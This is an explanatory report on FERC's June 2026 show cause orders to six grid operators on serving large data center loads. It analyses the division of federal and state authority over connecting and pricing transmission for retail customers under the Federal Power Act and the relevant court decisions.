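# Federal and state authority in FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting data centers to the grid

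## How power over electricity is divided, and what FERC did in June 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. On June 18, 2026, it issued one order to each of the six regional grid operators under its authority, directing them to defend or change their rules for serving very large new customers. Most of the expected demand comes from data centers, which house the computers that run artificial intelligence and other online services. States have long overseen how customers connect to the grid and what they pay, so the orders concern the boundary between federal and state power that Congress drew in 1935.

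### From the power plant to the meter

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to most homes and businesses. Sources differ on the voltage at which transmission begins. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, uses 100 kilovolts (kV), while the law firm Hogan Lovells gives 69 kV as typical.

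In the early 1900s, the states gave each electric utility a monopoly in a defined territory. In return, the utility had to serve everyone there, and a state regulator, usually called a commission, had to approve its rates. Most utilities owned everything from the power plant to the customer's meter, so one state commission could oversee nearly all of it. The Federal Power Act of 1935 put interstate transmission and wholesale sales under federal regulation and left most other matters to the states. For some decades the federal share was modest, because most of what utilities did was retail service, which the states regulated. Smith (2016) testified to the House of Representatives that the federal commission's main work in that period was reviewing the prices at which one utility sold power to another.

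The Act defines a wholesale sale as a sale for resale, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Federal Power Act* explains. For example, a plant owner sells power to a utility, which resells it to households. A retail sale is a sale to whoever will use the power, regardless of volume, so a steelworks or a data center is a retail customer even if it uses more power than the town around it.

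Traditionally the work divides like this:

| Stage or decision | Who has governed it |
|---|---|
| Choosing and siting power plants | Mostly the states |
| Having enough generating capacity to meet demand (resource adequacy) | State and local regulators |
| Wholesale sales in interstate commerce | FERC |
| Rates and terms of interstate transmission | FERC |
| Siting and permitting of transmission lines | Mostly the states |
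| Local distribution | State and local regulators |
| Retail sales | State and local regulators |

There are exceptions. City-owned utilities and member-owned cooperatives generally answer to local governments or their own boards rather than a state commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025). FERC's authority over wholesale power does not cover most of Texas, where the grid does not exchange electricity with neighboring states.

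Federal and state regulators both affect a customer's monthly electricity bill. The retail rate adds together the wholesale cost of generation, the costs of transmission and distribution, and any other charges the state or local regulator has approved, such as help for low-income customers. FERC sets the transmission rates, which generally pass through to the customer, as Lawson and colleagues note. A state commission therefore approves a retail price that includes costs it doesn't control.

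### Who runs the grid, and who buys service on it

Late in the 20th century, federal and state policy opened power generation to competition in many regions, while the wires remained monopolies. In much of the country, a grid operator (formally a regional transmission organization or independent system operator) now runs both the transmission system across many utilities' territories and the auctions that set wholesale prices. The largest is PJM Interconnection, which manages transmission for more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. FERC regulates five others, covering the middle of the continent (MISO), the southern and central plains (SPP), California, New York and New England. A seventh operator runs most of the Texas grid, outside FERC's jurisdiction. The Northwest, the Southwest and the Southeast have no grid operator, so the June orders do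 not cover the utilities there.

Each of the six operators has a tariff, a document on file with FERC that sets the rates, terms and conditions of transmission service. An operator cannot change its tariff on its own. Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* explains that FERC regulates by issuing orders, some of which approve or reject particular tariff changes, and that the resulting rates must be "just and reasonable".

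Retail customers get transmission in one of two ways. Under bundled service, the utility sells energy and delivery together at one retail price. Under unbundled service, the seller charges for transmission separately, typically because state law lets customers choose who supplies their energy. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), the proposal that led to the June orders, describes how FERC treated the two differently in 1996. FERC required utilities to offer transmission to others on non-discriminatory terms and to state their transmission rates separately from their generation rates, but it declined to extend that requirement to the transmission inside bundled retail sales.

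A tariff also limits who may buy transmission service. The buyer must be an "eligible customer", which in PJM usually means a utility, a power marketer or a company generating power for resale. A retail customer qualifies only if it takes unbundled transmission service, either because the state requires the utility to offer it or because the utility does so voluntarily. When a data center takes bundled service, its utility is the transmission customer, so the June orders refer to "transmission service to Eligible Customers on behalf of large loads". "Load" is the industry's word for demand, or for the customer who creates it.

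Before a utility serves a large new load, engineers must determine whether the existing lines can carry the extra power. If they cannot, someone must build a network upgrade, which is an addition to the shared transmission system. In PJM, the customer's request to connect physically goes to the local transmission owner, which has its own study process. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the June order addressed to PJM, describes who pays for upgrades. When the owner's local planning shows that new load requires an upgrade, the transmission customers in that owner's zone pay for it, and PJM checks only that the project does not harm the wider system. When several large loads together create a regional need, PJM spreads half the cost of a major reliability project across the whole region by each zone's share of demand and assigns the other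 half to the zones that use the new line.

### Why data centers strain the division

A data center can contract with a particular power plant or build its own generation on site, but most developers prefer to buy from the local utility like any other customer. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which only 25% of planned data center capacity was meant to rely on its own generation, and very little of that was running by mid-2026. Data centers therefore usually buy power through a retail sale in a single state, at a price the state commission oversees. On the traditional view, this gives the states authority over the customer.

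The physical facts support the opposite conclusion. According to CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, 20 to 30 megawatts (MW) once counted as a large load, but the data centers now shaping the system routinely exceed 200 to 300 MW. The average American home spent $1,380 on electricity in 2020, at about 13.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the Congressional Research Service, which implies a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. A 300 MW data center at full power therefore uses about as much electricity as 250,000 homes. Customers this large often connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system and skip local distribution, the part of the network that belongs most clearly to the states.

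Heavy industry has long done the same without provoking a dispute over who has authority, but new load is now larger and arriving faster. In June, FERC reported PJM's forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts (GW, each a thousand megawatts) from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that growth. An updated forecast in January 2026 lowered the 2030 peak by 875 megawatts, less than 3% of the expected growth. Some individual utilities expect even more growth relative to their size. AES Ohio forecasts 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its present peak.

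A Department of Energy study that Lawson and colleagues summarize estimated that data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030.

Demand seems certain to grow, but these forecasts of how much deserve some suspicion. ComEd, the utility serving Chicago, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had forecast a year earlier. An estimate that more than doubles in a year is a weak basis for building lines that last for decades. Lawson and colleagues also report a Goldman Sachs finding that only about 50 to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next year or two will come online on time. Grid operators in many areas lowered their forecasts for the summer of 2026 because large customers were connecting more slowly than planned. Even so, the body that monitors the grid's reliability expected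 that summer's peak to be 11 GW above the previous year's, largely because of data centers.

The uncertainty matters to the dispute over authority because upgrades cost money whether or not the customer turns up. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. The figure is Buckeye's own, and it has an interest in the matter because its members help pay for the regional grid. But costs can clearly spread this way. If a utility agrees to serve a retail customer in one state and the grid needs new lines as a result, part of the cost can end up in FERC-regulated rates that people in other states pay. Their own state commission had no say in the retail sale, and the commission that oversaw it has no authority over their bills.

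### From October 2025 to June 2026

FERC has set standard terms for connecting power plants to the grid since 2003, but it had no comparable terms for customers. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a draft that an agency uses to ask questions before it proposes a rule. In his covering letter, Wright acknowledged that FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections" and argued that it should now do so for loads above 20 MW that connect directly to the transmission system. The Department of Energy asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

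Four days later, FERC invited public comment on the proposal (*Notice Inviting Comments*, 2025) and received more than 3,500 pages. While the proposal was pending, FERC also decided narrower cases. On December 18, 2025, it found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because the terms for co-located load were unclear. Co-located load means customers connected on the generator's side of the point where the generator meets the grid. In January 2026, FERC approved a faster study process for large loads in SPP. Two weeks before the Secretary's deadline, it postponed its decision on the main proposal and promised to act by the end of June (*Order Regarding Intent to Act*, 2026).

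FERC took that action on June 18, 2026, by issuing six show cause orders. A show cause order makes preliminary findings and tells a regulated company to defend its rules or say how to fix them. FERC provisionally found that the operators' tariffs appear to be unjust and unreasonable because they lack clear and consistent provisions for serving large loads. It gave each operator and the utilities that own the lines 60 days to show why the existing tariff is still acceptable or explain what changes would fix it. It also asked for a report within 30 days on how each region will have enough generation. The orders changed no tariff and prescribed no rules that the operators must adopt, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* states explicitly.

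FERC issued six orders on connecting data centers, one for each regional grid operator, in separate dockets numbered EL26-67 to EL26-72. Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs* lists which docket belongs to which operator. The orders, which the Department of Energy (2026) called "parallel", raise the same broad topics, but the details differ by region. The topics include how to study new loads, how to keep costs from shifting onto other customers, and what service to offer customers willing to cut their use when the grid is short of capacity. For PJM, FERC suggested that a large load could reasonably mean a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site, connected above 69 kV and not co-located with generation. Each operator may propose its own definition. FERC left co-located load in PJM to a separate case it had already begun.

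FERC had never before asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026), and the national association of state commissions had warned it against regulating data centers. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, answered at the June meeting that nothing in the orders intrudes on the states' power over generation or retail sales. In its fact sheet, FERC said it would guard against cost shifting among transmission customers and leave the states to prevent it among retail customers. Data centers involve both state and federal authority because they buy electricity at retail and their demand helps determine what must be built on the interstate system. This raises the question of which government sets the terms when a retail customer connects to an interstate grid.

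## What the Federal Power Act and the courts say

No provision of the Federal Power Act specifically covers connecting a large retail customer to the grid. Both sides therefore rely on the general division of authority in section 201, the duties about rates in sections 205 and 206, and court decisions. None of those decisions involved a data center, so their relevance depends on what each court had to decide.

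### The text of section 201

Section 201 opens with a declaration of policy. Under subsection (a), federal regulation of interstate transmission and wholesale sales is necessary in the public interest but extends "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States." The courts have given that phrase little force, though taken alone it would settle most disputes in the states' favor. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that a declaration of policy cannot nullify "a clear and specific grant of jurisdiction", and it repeated the point in *New York v. FERC* (2002), probably the most important decision on this subject.

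Subsection (b)(1) contains the specific grants of federal authority. Its first sentence applies the Act to interstate transmission and to sales of electricity "at wholesale in interstate commerce", and excludes nearly every other sale. The words "at wholesale" limit only the sales, not transmission, and the federal claim over data centers depends heavily on that difference.

The second sentence deals with facilities. FERC has jurisdiction over all the facilities that carry out interstate transmission and wholesale sales. Unless the Act specifically provides otherwise, it has none over facilities that:

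- generate electricity
- distribute it locally
- transmit it only in intrastate commerce
- transmit electricity "consumed wholly by the transmitter"

The last exclusion seems to cover a company that runs its own line from its own power plant to its own data center. It does not cover the more common kind of developer, who buys power from a utility.

The exclusion for intrastate transmission is narrow because power mixes on a shared grid. Under subsection (c), transmission is interstate when electricity leaves one state and someone consumes it in another. This can include transmission from a Virginia power plant to a Virginia data center, since the plant's power mixes with power that crosses state lines. In 1972, the Supreme Court accepted that a Florida utility was transmitting in interstate commerce because its system was connected, through its neighbors, to generators and customers in other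 states. In 2002, the Court described all electricity entering the grid as part of "a vast pool of energy" in interstate commerce, except in Hawaii, Alaska and most of Texas.

The Act also limits whom FERC can regulate. Most of the Act's duties fall on a "public utility", which subsection (e) defines as anyone who owns or operates facilities under FERC's jurisdiction. A data center that only buys power does not fit the definition, so FERC has to act through the grid operator or the company that owns the lines. Subsection (f) exempts government bodies, along with electric cooperatives that have federal rural financing or sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. FERC therefore did not require five of PJM's transmission owners, including Cleveland's city utility and the Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative, to answer the June order, but it kept the power to review their rates where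 those are part of PJM's tariff.

### The duty to keep rates just and reasonable

Section 205 requires a public utility's rates for FERC-regulated transmission and sales to be just and reasonable. The utility may not give any customer an undue preference or maintain unreasonable differences between places or classes of service, and it must file its terms with FERC. FERC's regulations, in the eCFR's *Filing of Rate Schedules and Tariffs*, extend the filing duty beyond prices to the "practices, rules and regulations affecting" them.

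Under Section 206, if FERC finds after a hearing that a rate is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, it must determine a lawful replacement and impose it by order. The same applies to any "rule, regulation, practice, or contract affecting such rate". FERC must make that finding before it can impose a replacement, and it carries the burden of proof. The June orders made only preliminary findings, so they had not reached that stage.

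The phrase "such rate" refers to what a public utility charges for transmission or sales that FERC regulates. The retail price on a data center's bill is not such a rate, even though part of it pays for transmission. To use section 206, FERC must therefore identify a federal rate and show that the practice it objects to affects that rate.

### Order No. 888 and transmission to retail customers

FERC made its most ambitious use of sections 205 and 206 in 1996. Until then, utilities that owned transmission lines could refuse to carry a competitor's power or carry it on worse terms than their own. A 1992 law allowed FERC to order individual utilities to open their lines, and it did so in 12 separate proceedings before concluding that this was too slow and costly. It then returned to sections 205 and 206, which date from 1935, found undue discrimination across the industry, and issued Order No.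 888.

Each utility now had to price transmission separately and use the same tariff as everyone else when transmitting power for its own wholesale trades. FERC applied similar terms to unbundled retail transmission but not to bundled retail transmission. New York and other states challenged FERC because they thought it had gone too far, while the power trader Enron thought it had not gone far enough and brought its own challenge.

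New York argued that Congress had drawn the boundary between wholesale and retail, leaving every part of a retail transaction to the states. The argument had some historical support. In 1927, the Supreme Court had ruled that neither Rhode Island nor Massachusetts could regulate a sale of power from one state to the other, and New York maintained that Congress passed the 1935 Act only to fill that gap. All nine justices rejected the argument. They reasoned that the Act covers transmission as well as the kind of sale at issue in 1927, and that Congress gave FERC authority over interstate transmission whether the buyer resells the power or uses it.

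New York also asked the Supreme Court to apply a presumption against displacing state law. The Court refused, because that presumption applies when a state law conflicts with a valid federal one. When the dispute is about how much power Congress gave an agency, a court reads the statute "without any presumption one way or the other." The same rule would apply to state commissions challenging FERC over data centers, so they would need to show that the statute's text supports their position.

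The holding is narrower than it may sound. The justices found that Order No. 888 left the states' reserved powers intact, and they cited limits that FERC had accepted. FERC had not regulated retail sales of energy, and it had disclaimed any power to order transmission directly to an ultimate consumer. It had also acknowledged that states kept control over the siting of generation and transmission, the reliability of local service and the planning of each utility's resources.

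### The unanswered question about bundled service

Enron argued that once FERC had found discrimination, it had to extend the same terms to bundled retail customers. Six justices disagreed. They reasoned that FERC had set out to fix the wholesale market and could reasonably think its remedy sufficient for that. FERC could also decline to take on what it called "numerous difficult jurisdictional issues" in that proceeding. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the Act gives FERC authority over bundled retail transmission. It added that if FERC investigated the retail market and found undue discrimination there, the remedy "could very well involve" regulating bundled transmission.

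Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Scalia and Kennedy, thought the Act's text settled the question, because it never uses the words "bundled" or "unbundled" and distinguishes only interstate from intrastate transmission. He also argued that electricity spreads over every available path, so nobody can separate the transmission that serves a bundled sale from the transmission that serves any other. He objected that, under FERC's approach, the extent of federal power depends on whether a state or utility has chosen to itemize the bill. Thomas would have sent the matter back to FERC for a properly reasoned decision rather than ordering it to regulate bundled service.

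The textual argument seems strong, but a serious objection is that delivery is part of what a bundled customer buys, and section 201 leaves retail sales to the states. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to FERC, reviewed the case and thought a regulator could reasonably classify bundled transmission either way.

One appeals court had gone further in the states' favor. Northern States Power, a midwestern utility, proposed to protect its bundled retail customers ahead of its wholesale transmission customers when it had to curtail service, and FERC rejected the proposal. In 1999, the Eighth Circuit held that FERC had exceeded its authority, since FERC conceded that it had no jurisdiction over the state's regulation of bundled retail sales. Thomas mentioned the case in a footnote without endorsing its conclusion, and the majority did not discuss it. The decision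 could still matter because the Eighth Circuit covers several states served by MISO and SPP, including the state where SPP has its headquarters.

### Where transmission stops and local distribution begins

In Order No. 888, FERC also adopted a seven-factor test to tell transmission lines from local distribution lines. The D.C. Circuit approved the test, then enforced it against FERC in a case about the Midwest grid operator now called MISO. MISO's tariff allowed unbundled retail customers to take distribution service on federal terms. Detroit Edison objected that its customers could use the tariff to avoid charges imposed by the Michigan commission.

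FERC's main defense in *Detroit Edison Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2003) was that it could regulate any distribution facility that did not serve retail customers exclusively. Judge Sentelle answered that the Act excludes facilities "used in local distribution", and that FERC was in effect adding the word "exclusively". FERC's reading would have taken a good deal of authority from the states, since many local lines serve some wholesale purpose. FERC has authority over a wholesale transaction that uses a local line, but that authority does not extend to retail service on the same line.

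FERC also pointed to section 212(h), which prohibits it from ordering a utility to carry power directly to an ultimate consumer. FERC argued that it had not ordered this, because the tariff applied only where a state or utility had already chosen to unbundle. Sentelle called this argument "fundamentally wrongheaded". Sections 201 and 212(h) are separate limits, and FERC must respect both. A state that opens its retail market does not give up its authority over local distribution.

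The decision protects ordinary distribution service, but large data centers often connect at transmission voltage. The table below applies FERC's seven factors to a hypothetical case in which a utility builds a dedicated high-voltage line from the network to a single data center campus. No court has ruled on these facts, and the details of a real project could change the answers.

| Sign that a line is local distribution | Dedicated high-voltage line to one data center |
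|---|---|
| It is close to retail customers | Yes |
| It is mainly radial, branching off the network without looping back | Depends on the design |
| Power flows in and rarely flows out | Yes, unless the site exports its own generation |
| Power does not travel on to another market | Yes |
| Customers use the power within a fairly small area | Yes |
| Meters at the boundary with the transmission system measure the inflow | Probably |
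| It operates at reduced voltage | No |

Based on these answers, the dedicated line has more features of local distribution than its voltage suggests. A line above FERC's suggested 69 kV threshold is therefore not necessarily under federal jurisdiction. FERC has a much stronger claim to jurisdiction over the shared network beyond the dedicated line.

### How directly a practice must affect a rate

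If courts read the word "affecting" in section 206 literally, FERC could regulate almost anything. The prices of steel, fuel and labor all affect the price of electricity, and so does every customer's decision to turn on a machine. The Supreme Court set a limit in 2016, in a case about demand response, which means paying electricity users to use less when supplies are tight.

FERC had required grid operators to pay for these reductions at the market price generators receive for power. The trade association for competitive power suppliers sued, in a case usually known as *EPSA*. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Vindicates FERC's Demand Response Policy in 6-2 Vote*, the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, reasoning that demand response is a retail matter because it involves retail consumption. The Supreme Court reversed. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power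 Supply Association* reports the holding that FERC could regulate these payments because the practices at issue "directly affect wholesale rates".

A direct effect on wholesale prices was not enough by itself. The Court also found that FERC had not regulated retail sales and that the challengers' view would conflict with the Act's core purpose, as SCOTUSblog notes. Justice Kagan's majority opinion gave the example of a federal rule forcing every consumer to buy a certain amount of electricity. Such a rule would plainly change wholesale prices, but FERC could not issue it because it would regulate retail purchases.

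Both sides can cite *EPSA* in the dispute over data centers. FERC can point out that a regulation aimed at a federal market is lawful even if it has large consequences for retail customers. The states can point out that a large effect on federal rates does not entitle FERC to regulate the retail transaction that causes it. The outcome then depends on how one describes what a particular rule regulates. Requiring a utility to give the grid operator a load forecast before taking transmission service looks federal, while requiring it to include certain prices in its contract with the data center looks like retail regulation. Many useful rules would probably fall somewhere between these.

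Extending *EPSA* to the June orders raises another difficulty. The demand response rule let each state's regulator bar its retail customers from taking part, and the Court thought this removed any remaining doubt about state authority. The Court did not hold that such a veto was necessary, but a federal rule that gave states no comparable choice would lack one of the features that made *EPSA* an easier case.

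### Limits on the states

Three months later, the Court applied the same division to a state program rather than a federal one. Maryland wanted a new gas-fired power plant and did not think PJM's market would produce one. As Verrill's *Hughes v. Talen Energy* explains, the state required utilities and other retail suppliers to sign a 20-year pricing contract with the plant's owner. The owner would sell into PJM's capacity auction, where generators earn money for promising to be available. If the auction price fell below the contract price, the suppliers paid the owner the difference. If it rose above the contract price, the owner paid them the difference.

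The justices ruled 8–0 against Maryland because FERC has exclusive jurisdiction over interstate wholesale rates, as SCOTUSblog's *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* explains. FERC had approved the auction to set this price, and Maryland had guaranteed the plant a different one. The Court deliberately kept its ruling narrow. The contract paid out only if the plant sold its capacity in the auction, and the Court left states free to encourage new generation by means that do not depend on participation in the wholesale market.

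A state commission could face the same problem if it tried to protect households by letting a utility pay less than the FERC-approved transmission rate. *Hughes* does not appear to bar the commission from deciding which retail customers pay that cost, or from requiring a data center to guarantee a minimum payment under a retail tariff, because those are terms of a retail sale.

A more recent case shows that states can also regulate utilities in ways that affect the interstate grid. Ohio requires its transmission utilities to join a regional operator. FERC normally rewards utilities that join by adding half a percentage point to their allowed return, but it denied this bonus to Dayton Power and Light, reasoning that a company doesn't need an incentive to do what state law already requires. Dayton argued that the Federal Power Act overrode Ohio's law. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument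 and upheld FERC's denial in *Dayton Power & Light Co. et al. v. FERC* (2025). The court also found that FERC had no good reason to remove the bonus from one Ohio utility while leaving it in the rates of two others.

According to Utility Dive, the court described Ohio as exercising its "intrastate authority". The phrase is somewhat surprising for a law about joining a 13-state grid, because the Supreme Court has understood interstate transmission broadly. The utilities sought review, arguing in part that appeals courts disagree about whether lines connected to the interstate grid can count as intrastate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on November 10, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Take up Electricity Incentives Dispute* (2025) reported. That refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning. *Dayton* is useful to states mainly as evidence that a law can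 affect participation in a federal market and still survive. The case did not involve connecting customers or allocating the cost of new lines.

### The choice of power plants

State authority is strongest over the choice of generation. In *Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Rao (2025) considered a plan by CenterPoint, an Indiana utility, to replace coal with wind, solar and two gas turbines totaling 460 MW. The state commission had earlier refused a single 850 MW gas unit, partly because CenterPoint had not properly considered alternatives, but it approved the smaller version. FERC then approved a 24-mile pipeline to supply the turbines.

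An environmental group argued that FERC should first have studied alternatives to gas, such as batteries or more renewable power. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because Indiana had already chosen its energy mix and FERC had no authority to second-guess that choice "on environmental or any other grounds."

This was a pipeline case under the Natural Gas Act and federal environmental law, so the court was not interpreting an electricity tariff. But Rao relied on the Federal Power Act's exclusion of generation facilities. The decision would be a serious obstacle to a FERC order requiring a state to build a particular kind of plant for its data centers. It has much less bearing on a rule about how quickly a grid operator must study a plant that someone has already decided to build, though faster studies might well influence what developers choose.

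### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, the *Chevron* doctrine gave FERC an advantage in disputes like these. Under the doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now use their own judgment to find the best reading of a statute. They may consider an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently, but they cannot defer to it merely because the text is unclear.

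*Loper Bright* probably has a limited effect on FERC. The Court based the unanimous part of *New York* on statutory language it found unambiguous, and *EPSA* did not rely on *Chevron* either. In *Detroit Edison*, FERC lost even though the court applied *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* also left in place the results of earlier cases decided under *Chevron*, so it does not by itself undo Order No. 888's exemption for bundled retail transmission.

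The change matters more for new claims. The D.C. Circuit upheld the bundled exemption partly because it deferred to FERC's choice between two reasonable readings of the statute. If FERC now tried to regulate bundled transmission, a court would interpret the statute for itself. This might favor FERC, since Thomas's argument from the text does not depend on deference. But FERC has long left the connection of retail customers to others, and that would weigh against it because courts give less respect to a new position than to a consistent one.

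FERC also keeps considerable freedom over matters within its jurisdiction. In *Loper Bright*, the Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The "just and reasonable" standard for rates seems a clear example. Judges would decide for themselves whether a data center's connection falls under section 201, but if it did, they would still give FERC room to decide what terms are reasonable. The Sixth Circuit took the newer approach to legal questions in *Dayton*, where it upheld FERC's policy on voluntary membership because it thought FERC had the "best reading" of the statute.

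### What remains undecided for retail load

A data center's purchase of energy from its utility is a retail sale, which the states regulate regardless of the customer's size. If the data center takes unbundled transmission, FERC regulates that service under *New York*. Section 212(h) prohibits FERC from ordering a utility to carry another supplier's power directly to the data center. States choose the generation, but they cannot replace a wholesale rate that FERC has approved.

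None of these authorities answers the following questions:

- **Is the physical connection part of transmission service?** FERC could treat the connection as the first step in using the interstate grid. A state could treat it as part of its power over retail service. *New York* concerned the terms for carrying power, and *Detroit Edison* concerned distribution. The closest analogies come from FERC's rules for connecting generators, whose owners sell power at wholesale and so differ from a data center in an important respect.
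- **Does FERC have authority over bundled retail transmission?** The Supreme Court expressly left this open. It matters because a state could otherwise keep a data center's transmission outside federal regulation by requiring one combined price.
- **Who regulates a high-voltage line that serves one customer?** The seven-factor test gives no obvious answer.
- **When does a condition on the utility become regulation of its customer?** FERC could require a utility to guarantee payment for network upgrades before it takes transmission service for a data center. The duty would fall on a transmission customer and would directly concern transmission costs, which fits *EPSA* fairly well. But the utility would almost certainly pass the guarantee on in its retail contract, and at some point a court might decide that the retail contract was what FERC was really regulating.

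In June, FERC expressly declined to assert new jurisdiction over the physical connection of large loads and relied on its authority over transmission service and rates, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026). That avoids the weakest part of the federal case but makes the last question on the list much more important.

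## FERC's earlier decisions on connecting generators and customers

FERC has treated some physical connections to the grid as part of transmission service since about 2000. It cited the main rulings in its December 2025 decision on co-located load in PJM, *Order on Show Cause Proceeding*. Those rulings covered power plants and some wholesale buyers. Whether they extend to a data center that simply buys power from its local utility depends on why FERC claimed authority in each.

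### Power plants

In *Tennessee Power* (2000), FERC treated interconnection as part of transmission service. A plant developer could therefore request a connection under a utility's existing tariff before arranging to send power to a particular buyer.

FERC took a similar view in a case involving the Laguna Irrigation District, a small public supplier in California. According to the CPUC, California's state commission, Laguna had won an exemption from certain charges for 8 MW of customer load and then asked Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) for interconnection and transmission service. PG&E objected. Laguna wanted the connection to supply its customers, so the case offers little guidance on a customer who will use the power itself.

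FERC's *Standardization of Generator Interconnection Agreements and Procedures* (2003), known as Order No. 2003, required public utilities nationwide to include in their tariffs standard procedures and a standard contract for connecting generators larger than 20 MW. The rule addressed the fact that a utility that owns both power plants and transmission lines can protect its plants by delaying a competitor's connection. When it reaffirmed the rule, FERC (2005) explained that standard terms would help to prevent undue discrimination and to lower prices by letting more generators compete.

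Order No. 2003 applied to generator owners who planned to sell power for resale or to transmit it in interstate commerce. FERC was more cautious about local distribution lines. The rule normally didn't cover the first generator to use one of these lines for wholesale sales, because no federal tariff yet covered the line. A second generator on the same line would be covered by the rule.

The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state commissions, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *NARUC v. FERC* (2007). The court described interconnections as "relationships between parties with respect to electricity flowing over facilities." On this view, FERC could set the terms of the relationship even where states kept authority over the facility. FERC could also require physical changes to equipment if they were closely enough related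 to transactions under its jurisdiction. The court noted that FERC had claimed authority over connections to distribution lines only when the connection served a wholesale sale and a federal tariff already covered the line.

FERC's earlier decisions can be applied to a data center in two ways. If FERC has authority over a connection because it is part of interstate transmission, it should not matter whether the customer resells the power, since *New York v. FERC* held that federal authority over transmission does not depend on resale. If the authority comes from the generator's wholesale sales, it doesn't extend to a data center, which makes no wholesale sales. FERC's language in these cases favors the broader reading, though every case it decided fits the narrower one.

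The reason for the rule also applies less well to data centers, because a utility has an obvious motive to obstruct a rival power plant but usually wants a large new customer. FERC would probably need different evidence to show that utilities discriminate against ordinary data centers.

### Wholesale buyers and the gap that remained

FERC extended the principle from generators to wholesale load in two later orders involving PG&E, in 2004 and 2006. In the 2006 order, it called interconnection "part and parcel" of interstate transmission and concluded that interconnection service was therefore part of the transmission service it regulates.

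These are the closest of the older precedents to a data center's situation, because power flows from the grid to the customer. A city utility and a data center may need nearly identical equipment for a new substation, but the utility buys power at wholesale and the data center buys it at retail. FERC could quote the 2006 language to support jurisdiction over the data center's connection, but that order did not involve retail customers.

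PJM told FERC in 2025 that utilities generally handled retail connections under their retail tariffs. Vistra, which owns power plants, argued that utilities' studies of new load therefore "live in a regulatory gap" even when the customer connects directly to the transmission system. It urged FERC to assert jurisdiction over these connections, perhaps through a separate inquiry. FERC had not done so when it took up co-located load.

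### How the dispute over co-located load began

Co-location was a narrower problem for FERC. A co-located data center changes how the neighboring power plant uses the grid, and FERC already regulated the plant's connection.

The evidence of inconsistent treatment was also stronger here. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, complained to FERC in November 2024 that PJM's tariff lacked rules for these arrangements. According to allegations in the record, Exelon, the parent of several local utilities, had delayed work on Constellation's requests because it thought the tariff did not allow such arrangements without wholesale transmission or retail distribution service. Exelon and another utility group, FirstEnergy, replied that Constellation had caused any delay by trying to bypass retail service in violation of Illinois law. Whoever was right, a utility in this dispute had a reason to resist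 a new load, because it might lose the business of delivering the power.

FERC issued a show cause order to PJM in February 2025. PJM defended its tariff but conceded that some clarification might be appropriate. It described eight ways to serve co-located load, three of which already existed, and supported only five.

### What FERC required in December 2025

In December 2025, FERC made a final finding that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable. The tariff did not explain what a generator had to do before serving co-located load, and the companies that owned the transmission lines had adopted different approaches. It also did not require anyone to take transmission service for a co-located data center, so PJM had no way to charge properly if the data center drew power from the grid.

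FERC also objected that the tariff offered no suitable service to customers willing to limit their use of the grid. If a data center expects to get most of its power from the plant next door, planning the grid to carry its full demand could lead to expensive construction that nobody needs. FERC's remedy was to require more choices. FERC listed four options in its summary of the order, the last three of them new:

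| Transmission service | How it works |
|---|---|
| Network service | The grid stands ready to serve the data center's full demand, and PJM bills for that demand even if the neighboring plant supplies some of it |
| Interim network service | PJM can interrupt service until it completes the necessary network upgrades |
| Firm contract demand | The customer reserves a fixed amount of firm service and must limit its withdrawals to that amount |
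| Non-firm contract demand | The customer reserves interruptible service, and may reserve none at all |

Suppose a 500 MW data center sits beside a nuclear plant and needs at most 100 MW from the grid. Its supplier would pay transmission charges on the full 500 MW under network service, but could reserve and pay for only 100 MW under firm contract demand.

The supplier would still pay for two supporting services on the full 500 MW: regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance, and black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout. FERC reasoned that a data center synchronized with the grid benefits from both, even when it draws no power.

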